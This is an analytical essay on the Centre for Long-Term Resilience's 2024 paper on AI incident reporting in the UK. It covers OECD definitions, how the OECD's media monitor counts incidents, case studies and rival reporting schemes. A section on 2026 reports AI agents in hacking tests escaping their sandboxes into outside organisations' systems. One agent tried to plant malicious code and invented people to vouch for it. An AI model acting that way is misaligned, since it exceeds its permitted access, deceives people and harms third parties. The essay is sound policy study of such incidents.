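# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 report on AI incident reporting in the UK

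## The report, its setting and what counts as an AI incident

*AI incident reporting* (2024), by Tommy Shaffer Shane, is a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London. It is about how the British government learns that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done harm. In aviation and medicine, authorities collect and investigate reports of accidents and failures so that others can learn from them, a practice known as incident reporting. Shaffer Shane argues that the UK has no effective equivalent for AI, and proposes three first steps to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was in charge of AI policy at the time and has since been abolished.

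CLTR released the paper in June 2024, shortly before the general election of 4 July. Verdict reported in *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring* that CLTR hoped the next government would take a firmer line on AI safety.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank founded in 2020, according to TIME. It says on its *About* page that it works on "extreme risks", such as engineered pandemics, the handover of important decisions to AI, and major accidents from AI in critical infrastructure. The Guardian, covering the paper in June 2024, reported that CLTR was largely funded by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to found Skype. Open Philanthropy became a donor later that year. In *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*, it recommended £4 million over three years, citing its interest in biosecurity and the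 risks of advanced AI. The paper's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, had worked at DSIT, to which the paper is addressed, on disinformation and on risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). He was also writing a doctoral thesis on AI incidents at King's College London, according to the biography *Tommy Shaffer Shane* at CNAS, an American think tank.

### Who looked after AI in 2024

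The UK had no general AI law in 2024 because the government preferred what it called a context-based approach, in which each existing regulator dealt with AI in its own field. The medicines regulator covered diagnostic software, the Financial Conduct Authority covered automated lending, and the Information Commissioner covered personal data. The government reasoned that risk depends on use. The same language model poses very different risks when it drafts marketing copy than when it advises a nurse on dosage.

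Some AI is hard to assign to a single sector. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build many applications, so a fault in it can affect a bank and a school at the same time. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how ministers told regulators to govern AI lightly where it was used and did not regulate the underlying technology.

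DSIT was supposed to coordinate the UK's oversight of AI risks. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its 2024 response to a consultation on the policy, announced a "central function" in the department, with a new team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. DSIT's Central AI Risk Function did that work. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tested advanced models but was not a regulator and could not order companies to change anything. Shaffer Shane wants both bodies to use incident reports as early warnings of larger harms, but finds that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents to give them.

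### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the fullest definition of an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

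An AI hazard is defined in the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Hazards include near misses, which are "events that could have led to an AI incident", and risks where nothing has happened yet. If hospital software recommends a fatal dose and the patient takes it, that is an incident. If a pharmacist spots the error in time, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. A credible warning that the software might one day make such an error can also be a hazard.

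An incident in this sense can occur without any fault in the AI system, because Perset and Aranda count deliberate misuse as "use". They also define harm broadly. Psychological harm falls under health, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss and damage to a company's reputation under property. Training a model on someone else's copyrighted work could be an incident before anyone has used the model. The definition does require that an AI system has led to actual harm, but because it can do so "indirectly", people could easily disagree about whether it did.

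The AI Incident Database, a public archive of contributor submissions, mainly news articles, defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm" event. It therefore counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD classifies them as hazards.

Incident reporting is a procedure for dealing with AI incidents, not just a list of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, break it down into seven design choices, including who submits and receives reports, how the authority enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. Building a database from news stories settles few of these choices. The hospital or company involved has no obligation to give the database information, and its editors cannot demand internal logs or order a repair. The AI Incident Database's own guidance is that readers should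 treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known inside the industry.

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), British public bodies fill in a template on what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. This record differs from an incident report. If a benefits office completed its record accurately and the tool began stopping people's payments in error a week later, the record could still be accurate. Shaffer Shane suggests extending the ATRS to cover incidents.

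AISI's job was to test models before release. Testers can find out what a model is able to do when they probe it, but they cannot find out what a council will use it for or what a lonely teenager will tell it.

### Where the 10,000 incidents come from

Shaffer Shane opens the report by stating that news outlets have recorded over 10,000 "safety incidents" in deployed AI systems since 2014. The Guardian attributed the figure to the OECD's monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers press reports worldwide.

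Software made the selection, and until November 2024 the monitor used a method described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, ran articles through a program that identified the people, companies and products named in each sentence. A language model then judged whether the sentence described an AI incident involving a given pair of them. The OECD gives the example of a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to stop at a junction and killed a 22-year-old, in which "Tesla" and "Autopilot" are the pair.

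The definitions of "AI" and "incident" were both broad. "AI" meant any machine doing something that people had once thought to need human intelligence, including simple statistical credit scoring. "Incident" covered four severity levels, the lowest of which was a hazard, meaning potential or hypothetical harm. The 10,000 incidents therefore came from a collection that mixed harms with possible harms, although the OECD had published definitions separating the two a month before CLTR's paper appeared.

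The model also made mistakes. On the OECD's test examples, 89 per cent of what it flagged really was an incident, and it found 90 per cent of the incidents there were. But 245 of those 339 examples were incidents, whereas in a day's news incidents are rare, and when true cases are rare a modest rate of false alarms can swamp them. The live total may well have held a larger share of errors than the test suggests. (The OECD had picked non-incidents that were hard to tell apart from the real thing, which pulls the other way.)

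The current method is more careful. Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event", and the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model filters out events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to decide whether it belongs with any of them. The OECD does not check the articles for accuracy, and it acknowledges that they probably cover only a subset of all incidents.

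At the start of December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page gave a total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up by some 600 in three weeks, or nearly 30 a day. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown from earlier in the year of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. More than a third of the entries therefore involved no actual harm by the monitor's classification. Excluding hazards, the monitor held fewer incidents two years after CLTR's paper than the 10,000 given in the first sentence of that paper, with the OECD relabelling its older entries by the new method.

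Some of the hazards are barely events, such as the entries dated 1 December 2026 on a stress test by the credit-rating agency Fitch that led to no downgrades and on a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. One entry labelled as an incident combines real attacks on Canadian government services with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network in Britain.

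Even a perfectly sorted list would not show how often AI does harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. If twice as many people talk to chatbots and the chatbots get no worse, the count should double. It also rises when newspapers cover chatbots more, even if there is no new harm. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a story with an arrest, a trial and a sentence may be counted three times.

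Databases probably miss more incidents than they double-count. They are very likely to include a shocking reply from a well-known American chatbot, but will almost certainly miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people write in English. One entry can also represent many cases of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. They conclude that, for most kinds of harm, a database probably gives a lower bound even if it counts some incidents twice.

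The OECD is fairly open about all this. It calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses the entries as patterns of coverage. The OECD also notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion doesn't measure safety either, since more articles about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any system safer.

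The incident count that opens the paper is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. It shows that AI goes wrong often enough for newspapers to report failures regularly. It cannot show that the failures were unanticipated, which is the claim it accompanies, or that they are becoming more frequent per use. Shaffer Shane's forecast that incidents will grow in number and scale is based on the spread of AI through society, which supports it better than the count does.

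### Four cases from the monitor

The Guardian illustrated the figure with examples from the monitor. The examples have so little in common that they are a useful test of the definition.

During the Labour Party's conference in October 2023, an audio clip circulated in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at his staff. The clip was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of his voice. This was clearly misuse, since the software did what its user wanted. It also counts as an incident under Perset and Aranda's notes, which include both disinformation and damage to a person's reputation. It is unclear how much damage the clip did to Starmer, who won a general election nine months later.

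In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced people of colour in uniform when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and it suspended the generation of images of people. This was a malfunction, though an odd one, because the setting responsible was deliberate. The harm was slight. Some people took offence, and the pictures falsified history, which might at a stretch count as harm to a community. The clearest harm on the OECD's list was to Google's own reputation, which counts as property. An authority that investigated every case of this sort would spend much of its time on damage to companies' reputations.

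Self-driving cars are a class of cases in which the harm is clear. The Tesla crash in the OECD's example killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver, and this driver had dropped a phone and was looking for it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided that both malfunction and misuse had contributed to the crash, and put a third of the responsibility on Tesla. An official using a reporting form that allowed only one cause could not have recorded this crash correctly.

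The hardest of the four cases to classify is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, planning to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged the plan. Police arrested him, and he later received a nine-year sentence. "Misuse" does not fit well, because Chail was not using the chatbot for a purpose its makers had tried to prevent. "Malfunction" fits little better, since warm agreement with the user is a large part of a companion app's appeal. As an attack on the Queen, the case was a near miss, and therefore a hazard. Calling it an incident requires identifying some other harm, perhaps to Chail's own mental health, and accepting that the chatbot contributed to it, which is difficult to establish because he was psychotic at the time.

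Shaffer Shane's own example of this kind is a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his life in 2023. The harm is clear, but the system may not have malfunctioned. A duty to report only malfunctions would have covered Gemini's images of soldiers but could have missed both the Belgian case and the one at Windsor. A duty to report only completed harm would have covered the Belgian case but might have missed the Windsor one, because the police got there in time.

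## The argument that government cannot see AI incidents

Shaffer Shane's case consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw when testing them.
2. Incident reporting has made other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and medicine, safer.
3. Existing UK regulators will collect some reports of AI incidents, but are unlikely to pick up the novel harms of frontier AI.
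4. So unless DSIT builds a reporting system, it will learn of those harms from the news.

The conclusion depends on the first and third premises. The second supports the proposed reporting scheme, because a government could be badly informed about AI incidents and still gain little from such a scheme.

Shaffer Shane expects the government to use reports in three ways. It could see how AI causes harm in practice and correct how it regulates or deploys a system. It could coordinate the response to a major incident, then look for the root cause and share the lesson with other sectors. It could also spot early warnings of larger harms. These uses call for different reports. A regulator needs many reports to see that its rules are failing, and these can arrive months late, while an emergency response may depend on a single report within hours. Early warnings come largely from near misses, which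 often have no victim who would complain.

### The four classes of incident

Shaffer Shane lists four classes of incident that DSIT would fail to see. The first is incidents in highly capable foundation models, such as bias and "misaligned agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, and a misaligned one pursues something its operators did not intend. In June 2024 there was little to report about such agents outside laboratories. Google's pictures of German soldiers, the result of a botched attempt to correct for bias, became known because users posted them online. No UK body had a right to hear about such failures from the developer.

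Shaffer Shane's summary mentions wrongly withdrawn benefits, miscarriages of justice and wrongly assessed exams as harms from the government's own use of AI, but names no cases. The best-known example of wrongly withdrawn benefits is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit claims for checking, and the model gave claimants without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often over small paperwork errors. A lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years uncovering what had happened, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

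In Britain, complaints about a similar failure would have gone first to the Department for Work and Pensions, which would itself have been responsible for the failure. Claimants could have appealed individually to a tribunal. The Information Commissioner receives reports of personal data breaches, but an unfair risk score is not normally a breach.

The exam case is probably that of 2020, although this is an inference. After England cancelled its exams because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' assessments using a formula that took account of each school's past results. The formula lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students across the country received their results on the morning of 13 August, so the failure was obvious without a reporting system. Protests followed, and the government abandoned the formula four days later.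 Anyone reporting the failure would naturally have gone to Ofqual, which had designed the formula.

"Miscarriages of justice" seems to refer to the Post Office's Horizon system, though this too is an inference. Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in local branches' accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran those branches. Many had reported the problem to the Post Office's helpline, whose staff told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. *Computer Weekly* published their stories in 2009, and the High Court found in 2019 that earlier versions of the software had not been reliable.

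Only the Dutch system was clearly AI, and even there much of the harm came from officials and from a harsh law on repayments. Ofqual's formula was a statistical procedure that involved no machine learning, so it counts as AI only under a definition as loose as the one the OECD's monitor once used. Horizon was not AI. If Shaffer Shane had these cases in mind, they are evidence about public bodies and faulty computer systems in general. Horizon does support the proposal to send reports to someone outside the organisation at fault, because the Post Office had plenty of incident reports and failed to act on them.

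The misuse class includes disinformation campaigns and attempts to develop biological weapons. In May 2024, a few weeks before CLTR's paper, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations using its models. OpenAI could find them because it could see what its users were doing, but no UK law required it to tell DSIT. News reports may be an even poorer source than usual for such incidents, since the public hears only what the developer chooses to publish, and a company that has blocked someone asking about pathogens has good reasons to keep quiet.

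The only case that Shaffer Shane's summary identifies is in the class of companions, tutors and therapists. A Belgian man took his own life in 2023 after talking for about six weeks with a chatbot on a companion app, mostly about his fears over climate change. His widow found the conversations and took them to the newspaper *La Libre*. Had he lived in England, a coroner would have investigated the death and could have written to anyone with the power to prevent another, but would have had no duty to tell DSIT. The medicines regulator receives reports of serious incidents from makers of medical devices, which can include therapy software, but a companion app that makes no medical claims falls outside its remit.

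### Aviation, medicine and who would report

Shaffer Shane calls incident reporting a "proven safety mechanism". According to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, Shaffer Shane told the Guardian that it had played "a transformative role" in industries such as aviation and medicine.

The model most people have in mind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in the United States in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an amateur pilot describes filing a report after clipping a corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so the pilot heard a refusal as permission to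 enter. Nothing bad happened, but a hundred such reports might persuade controllers to change their wording.

The AI Incident Database also cites aviation, whose safety record it attributes largely to archiving and analysing accidents. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting, because over the same decades aircraft acquired better engines and collision-warning systems, and crews trained in better simulators. Medicine is weaker evidence still, because hospitals have had reporting schemes for decades and researchers who review patients' notes keep finding errors that staff never reported.

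A larger difficulty is that the people who notice AI incidents are rarely in the position of the pilot, who knew that something had gone wrong, knew where to report it and gained legal protection by doing so. Someone turned down by a credit model may not know that a model was involved. The Belgian man's widow did know, but she had no obvious office to write to, and a scheme that protects professionals from punishment would have given her no reason to come forward.

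Developers know more about AI incidents than the government does, but they compete with each other, and an account of how an unreleased model failed can reveal its capabilities to competitors as well as to the authorities. Leading developers have agreed to share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the agreement covers national security and public safety, with three categories of information: exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement. None of the categories would obviously cover a chatbot that encourages a suicide.

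Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks careful companies have reason to want public statistics. Without them, McGregor told Bloomberg Government, the public will blame the whole industry for harm done by its least responsible member, as Basu reports in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. McGregor added that people trust aviation more because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. This is a good argument for making every company report, but it gives a company little reason to volunteer first, because the only company with incidents on the record will look like the most dangerous one. An equivalent figure for AI would also require developers to disclose how much people use their systems.

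Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, studied reporting in other sectors and proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. This suits AI better than copying the aviation scheme, because a duty to report could apply to developers, who have the logs, while members of the public could report harms that developers never see. Employees could also report incidents, but according to the trade-press article *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, employment lawyer Will Burrows warned that whistleblowers who went to DSIT before telling their employer might have no protection against retaliation under British law.

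### Whether existing rules are enough

In the same article, Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, made the most direct objection to the paper. She said that AI-specific rules for reporting security incidents "seem unnecessary" when comprehensive ones "such as NIS2" exist. NIS2 is an EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors to report significant cyber incidents. It does not apply in the UK, which has its own, older network security regulations, but Morin's objection would be much the same there.

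Morin was speaking only of security incidents. For those, the objection is reasonable, because a hospital that loses patient data through an AI tool already has somewhere to report it. Most of Shaffer Shane's examples are not security incidents. Nobody broke into the Dutch tax authority's model or the Belgian man's chatbot. The British regulations require operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service, but a benefits system can wrongly cut people off without being disrupted in that sense.

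Existing rules may be poorly suited even to AI security. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that any attempt to adapt current processes to AI security is "doomed to fail" because AI systems are too different from other software. "Doomed" is a strong word, but the difference is real. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary program by changing the faulty code, while a weakness in a trained model may not come from any particular line of code, and other models may share it.

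Nayan Jain of the digital studio ustwo also argued in the trade-press article that governance should stay with each industry because industries' needs differ. Shaffer Shane could accept most of this. Regulators could keep their powers and send copies of their reports to a central body, which is roughly what the paper suggests for the long run. A central body adds most when one foundation model fails in several industries at once, since each regulator would otherwise see only one odd case.

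### The AI agents of 2026

A real case of misaligned AI agents came to light two years after CLTR's paper. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

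Other disclosures followed quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its model Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations. In early August AISI disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, including ten in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, which would make this largely a near miss.

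These cases give the first premise qualified support. AISI wrote that the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Yet researchers had long predicted failures of this kind, as the title of the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis implies, and Shaffer Shane had listed them in 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Narayan also stressed in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that all of them arose in testing or development. The CLTR paper's opening count concerns deployed systems, and a reporting scheme limited to those would have missed all of these incidents.

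California had already made a similar choice in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But it covers only a short list of severe incidents and excludes evaluations of the sort OpenAI was running. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

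OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI finds the EU's rules weak after notification, because they do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The second of Shaffer Shane's three uses, an investigation into root causes, therefore depended on OpenAI's consent.

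The UK had no comparable rule to test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British policy. The government learned of AISI's incident directly, because its own staff were running the exercise, but it had no guaranteed source for the others. KQED notes that OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so British officials may have known more than the public did. But one case came out exactly as Shaffer Shane had feared, when Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

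Australia shows what can happen when a government has no proper channel for reports of AI incidents. On 18 June an OpenAI model got into four government systems, including one that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press coverage, gives the dates. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old tests. On 10 September it sent five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency in charge told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (2026) reports that officials were furious.

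The email came 84 days after the breach, but for about two thirds of that time OpenAI did not know about the breach either. A duty to report could have shortened only the last four weeks or so. A staffed office to receive the report would probably also have saved much of the 12 days between the email and the agency's first questions. Neither would have helped anyone notice the breach in June. Anthropic also found its earliest case months after it happened, when it searched its old test runs. Shaffer Shane's argument is about getting information to the government from those who have it, but in several of these cases nobody had it yet.

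GovAI's recommendations address parts of both problems. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and show that they had fixed them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. GovAI also proposes a trial of legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, similar to those for pilots in aviation. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. When Hugging Face announced that an agent had broken in, the public did not learn for several days that the agent was OpenAI's.

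## The reporting and preparedness system CLTR proposes

Shaffer Shane recommended three "immediate next steps" to DSIT in June 2024. DSIT could have started on all of them without new legislation, and none puts a duty on AI companies. CLTR called for compulsory reporting and emergency powers in a separate report in September 2025.

### The three recommendations

CLTR proposes that the government first set up a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services. Shaffer Shane calls this "low-hanging fruit" and suggests adding an incident section to the ATRS, the template in which public bodies already describe their algorithmic tools. The reports could go directly to a government body, and possibly to the public as well. But the ATRS covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people, so a fault in software that draws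 up staff rotas would probably go unrecorded, even if it left a hospital ward short of nurses.

DSIT would also send the regulators a formal request for information, known in Whitehall as a "commission", and consult experts on where the most worrying gaps are. Experts are needed because a regulator can list the incidents reported to it but may know little about those reported to nobody, such as many involving companion apps. The answers should also help DSIT work out who must take part in a reporting scheme and what would persuade them to.

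Finally, DSIT would build capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This could sit within the department's "central function" for AI risk. It would start with the most urgent gap found in the consultation, and might eventually collect every AI incident report that UK regulators receive. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compares the proposed hub to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The comparison is generous, because that branch's inspectors have legal powers to examine wreckage and question witnesses, while nothing in Shaffer Shane's summary would oblige a developer to hand over its logs.

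### An invented case

This invented case illustrates how the parts of the proposed system would fit together. A government department uses a language model to summarise medical letters for the officials who decide disability claims. In March the supplier updates the model, and the summaries start to omit conditions that appear late in long letters. In May an official happens to read a whole letter and notices that the summary has left out the claimant's epilepsy.

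Without a reporting system, the official would probably correct that one claim and perhaps complain to the IT desk. If there were a system, the department would fill in the incident section of the tool's ATRS record, stating what went wrong, when the problem began, and how many claims the tool has handled. It would suspend the tool, reread 2,000 letters, and reverse the 60 wrong refusals it found.

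The record goes to the DSIT team, which searches its database and finds that a hospital has reported odd gaps in its summaries of referral letters. Both organisations use the same foundation model, though neither could have known this. DSIT warns the model's other public-sector users and asks the supplier what changed in March. It then tells all public bodies to repeat their accuracy tests whenever a supplier updates a model.

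For the system to work here, an official has to read a letter even though the tool was meant to make that unnecessary. The hospital has to be part of the scheme, although it may not count as "the UK Government", and the supplier has to answer a question that it could legally ignore. The 60 claimants may never learn why the department refused them, because Shaffer Shane says only that incidents might be shared with the public.

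### What the recommendations leave open

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, sets out a far more detailed reporting scheme for the United States in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Ortega answers most of the seven design questions that Wei and Heim pose in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, while Shaffer Shane's summary leaves about half of them unanswered.

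| Design choice | Shaffer Shane, 2024 | Ortega, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly learning | Countering threats to national security |
| Who reports to whom | Public bodies to a government body; perhaps regulators to DSIT; developers and the public open | Developers of frontier models to a government agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and misuse | Extreme threats to national security |
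| Harm or near miss | Open | Both |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Open | Compulsory, within 24 hours |
| Anonymity | Open | None for the developer |
| What happens next | Monitoring, investigation and response, without stated powers | Containment, access to the model, compulsory improvements |

The incidents in Shaffer Shane's list would be hard to handle in a single database because some should be shared more widely than others. Wei and Heim point out that people can learn from a safety hazard only if they hear about it, whereas publicising a security weakness may help attackers. Everyone should hear the lesson about medical letters, but very few people should see a report that someone nearly obtained instructions for making a pathogen.

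Who should report is harder to decide for AI than for most industries because the relevant knowledge is so scattered. American aviation has a milder form of this problem and handles it with many reporting channels. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting wildlife in which one central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone provided 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent. A British scheme that took reports only from public bodies would cover the invented benefits case but not the suicide of the Belgian man, whose chatbot had no connection with any government.

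It is also debatable whether DSIT should receive the reports. It was not a regulator, which should have made people more willing to talk to it. But Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. DSIT could have been tempted to do the same, because it was promoting AI in public services and would have been collecting evidence of AI failures.

If AI resembles medicine, near misses would supply most of the reports. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. The scheme would need a threshold for reporting near misses, because excluding them would discard most of the evidence, while including them all could overwhelm a small DSIT team with paperwork.

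Experience in other industries suggests that a purely voluntary scheme would struggle. The American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system and had NASA run it too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. By contrast, manufacturers that are legally required to report supply about 90 per cent of the reports in the main American database of problems with drugs and medical devices, according to an estimate that Wei and Heim quote. They doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because AI developers have been reluctant to share technical information.

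Reporting systems usually identify companies that have a duty to report, at least to the authority, and protect the anonymity of individuals who fear retaliation. An ATRS record names the public body and the tool, so colleagues could easily guess which official had found the missing epilepsy. A separate confidential channel for staff would be a sensible addition.

### Tighter rules in Ortega's scheme and the EU code

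The most original part of Ortega's scheme is its definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose a national security threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically able person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. If such a person uses the model to find a serious flaw, that weakens the claim even if no attack follows. Near misses therefore count automatically, and officials do not have to decide how close they came to causing harm.

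The developer must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering the incident at the latest. The agency can coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and its documentation, and then require all relevant developers to improve their security. In the hypothetical benefits case, an agency with these powers could have made the supplier explain its update.

The agency in Ortega's scheme would never have heard of that case, however, because wrong refusals of disability benefit do not threaten national security. The scheme is precise partly because it is narrow. It also covers only publicly deployed models, so it would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. Another weakness is that the developer drafts the claims against which the agency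 judges incidents. It is hard for an incident to weaken a vague claim, so the agency would have to reject vague safety cases before release.

The EU has set longer deadlines that vary with the harm. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act also requires developers who don't sign it to report serious incidents.

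Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that two days is too slow for some emergencies, because responders may need information within hours or even minutes. But it may take more than 24 hours to connect a death with a chatbot. Wei and Heim suggest a phased reporting duty, in which the company sends a brief early notice and can amend it as it investigates. Officials could then start containing the damage before anyone knew the cause.

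### Whether compulsory reports would be any use

According to Basu, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer objects that disclosure mandates can yield little useful information and invite lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits also makes reports less informative, because a company that expects a claimant's lawyer to read its report will write as little as it can.

Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. When the American road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents car makers had to hand over, some gave confusing answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for those same defects.

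Basu reports a reply from Jeanmarie, who supports a federal incident database and says it would encourage companies to share incidents with the government instead of "pushing incidents under the carpet". Jeanmarie would make reporting compulsory only for grave events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. One of Basu's examples, an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had asked it only to check prices, would presumably fall into the voluntary group.

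That division would cut the number of useless reports, but it would do little to ease companies' fear of lawsuits, which is greatest when someone has died. Legal protection for the contents of reports would help more. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The protection would still have to let victims learn the underlying facts.

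Mandatory reporting can also do some good even if the reports are uninformative. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Thierer's objection is therefore a good reason to draft a reporting duty narrowly and protect candid reports, but a weaker reason to have none. It hardly applies to Shaffer Shane's first recommendation, under which public bodies would report their own incidents.

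### What CLTR added in 2025

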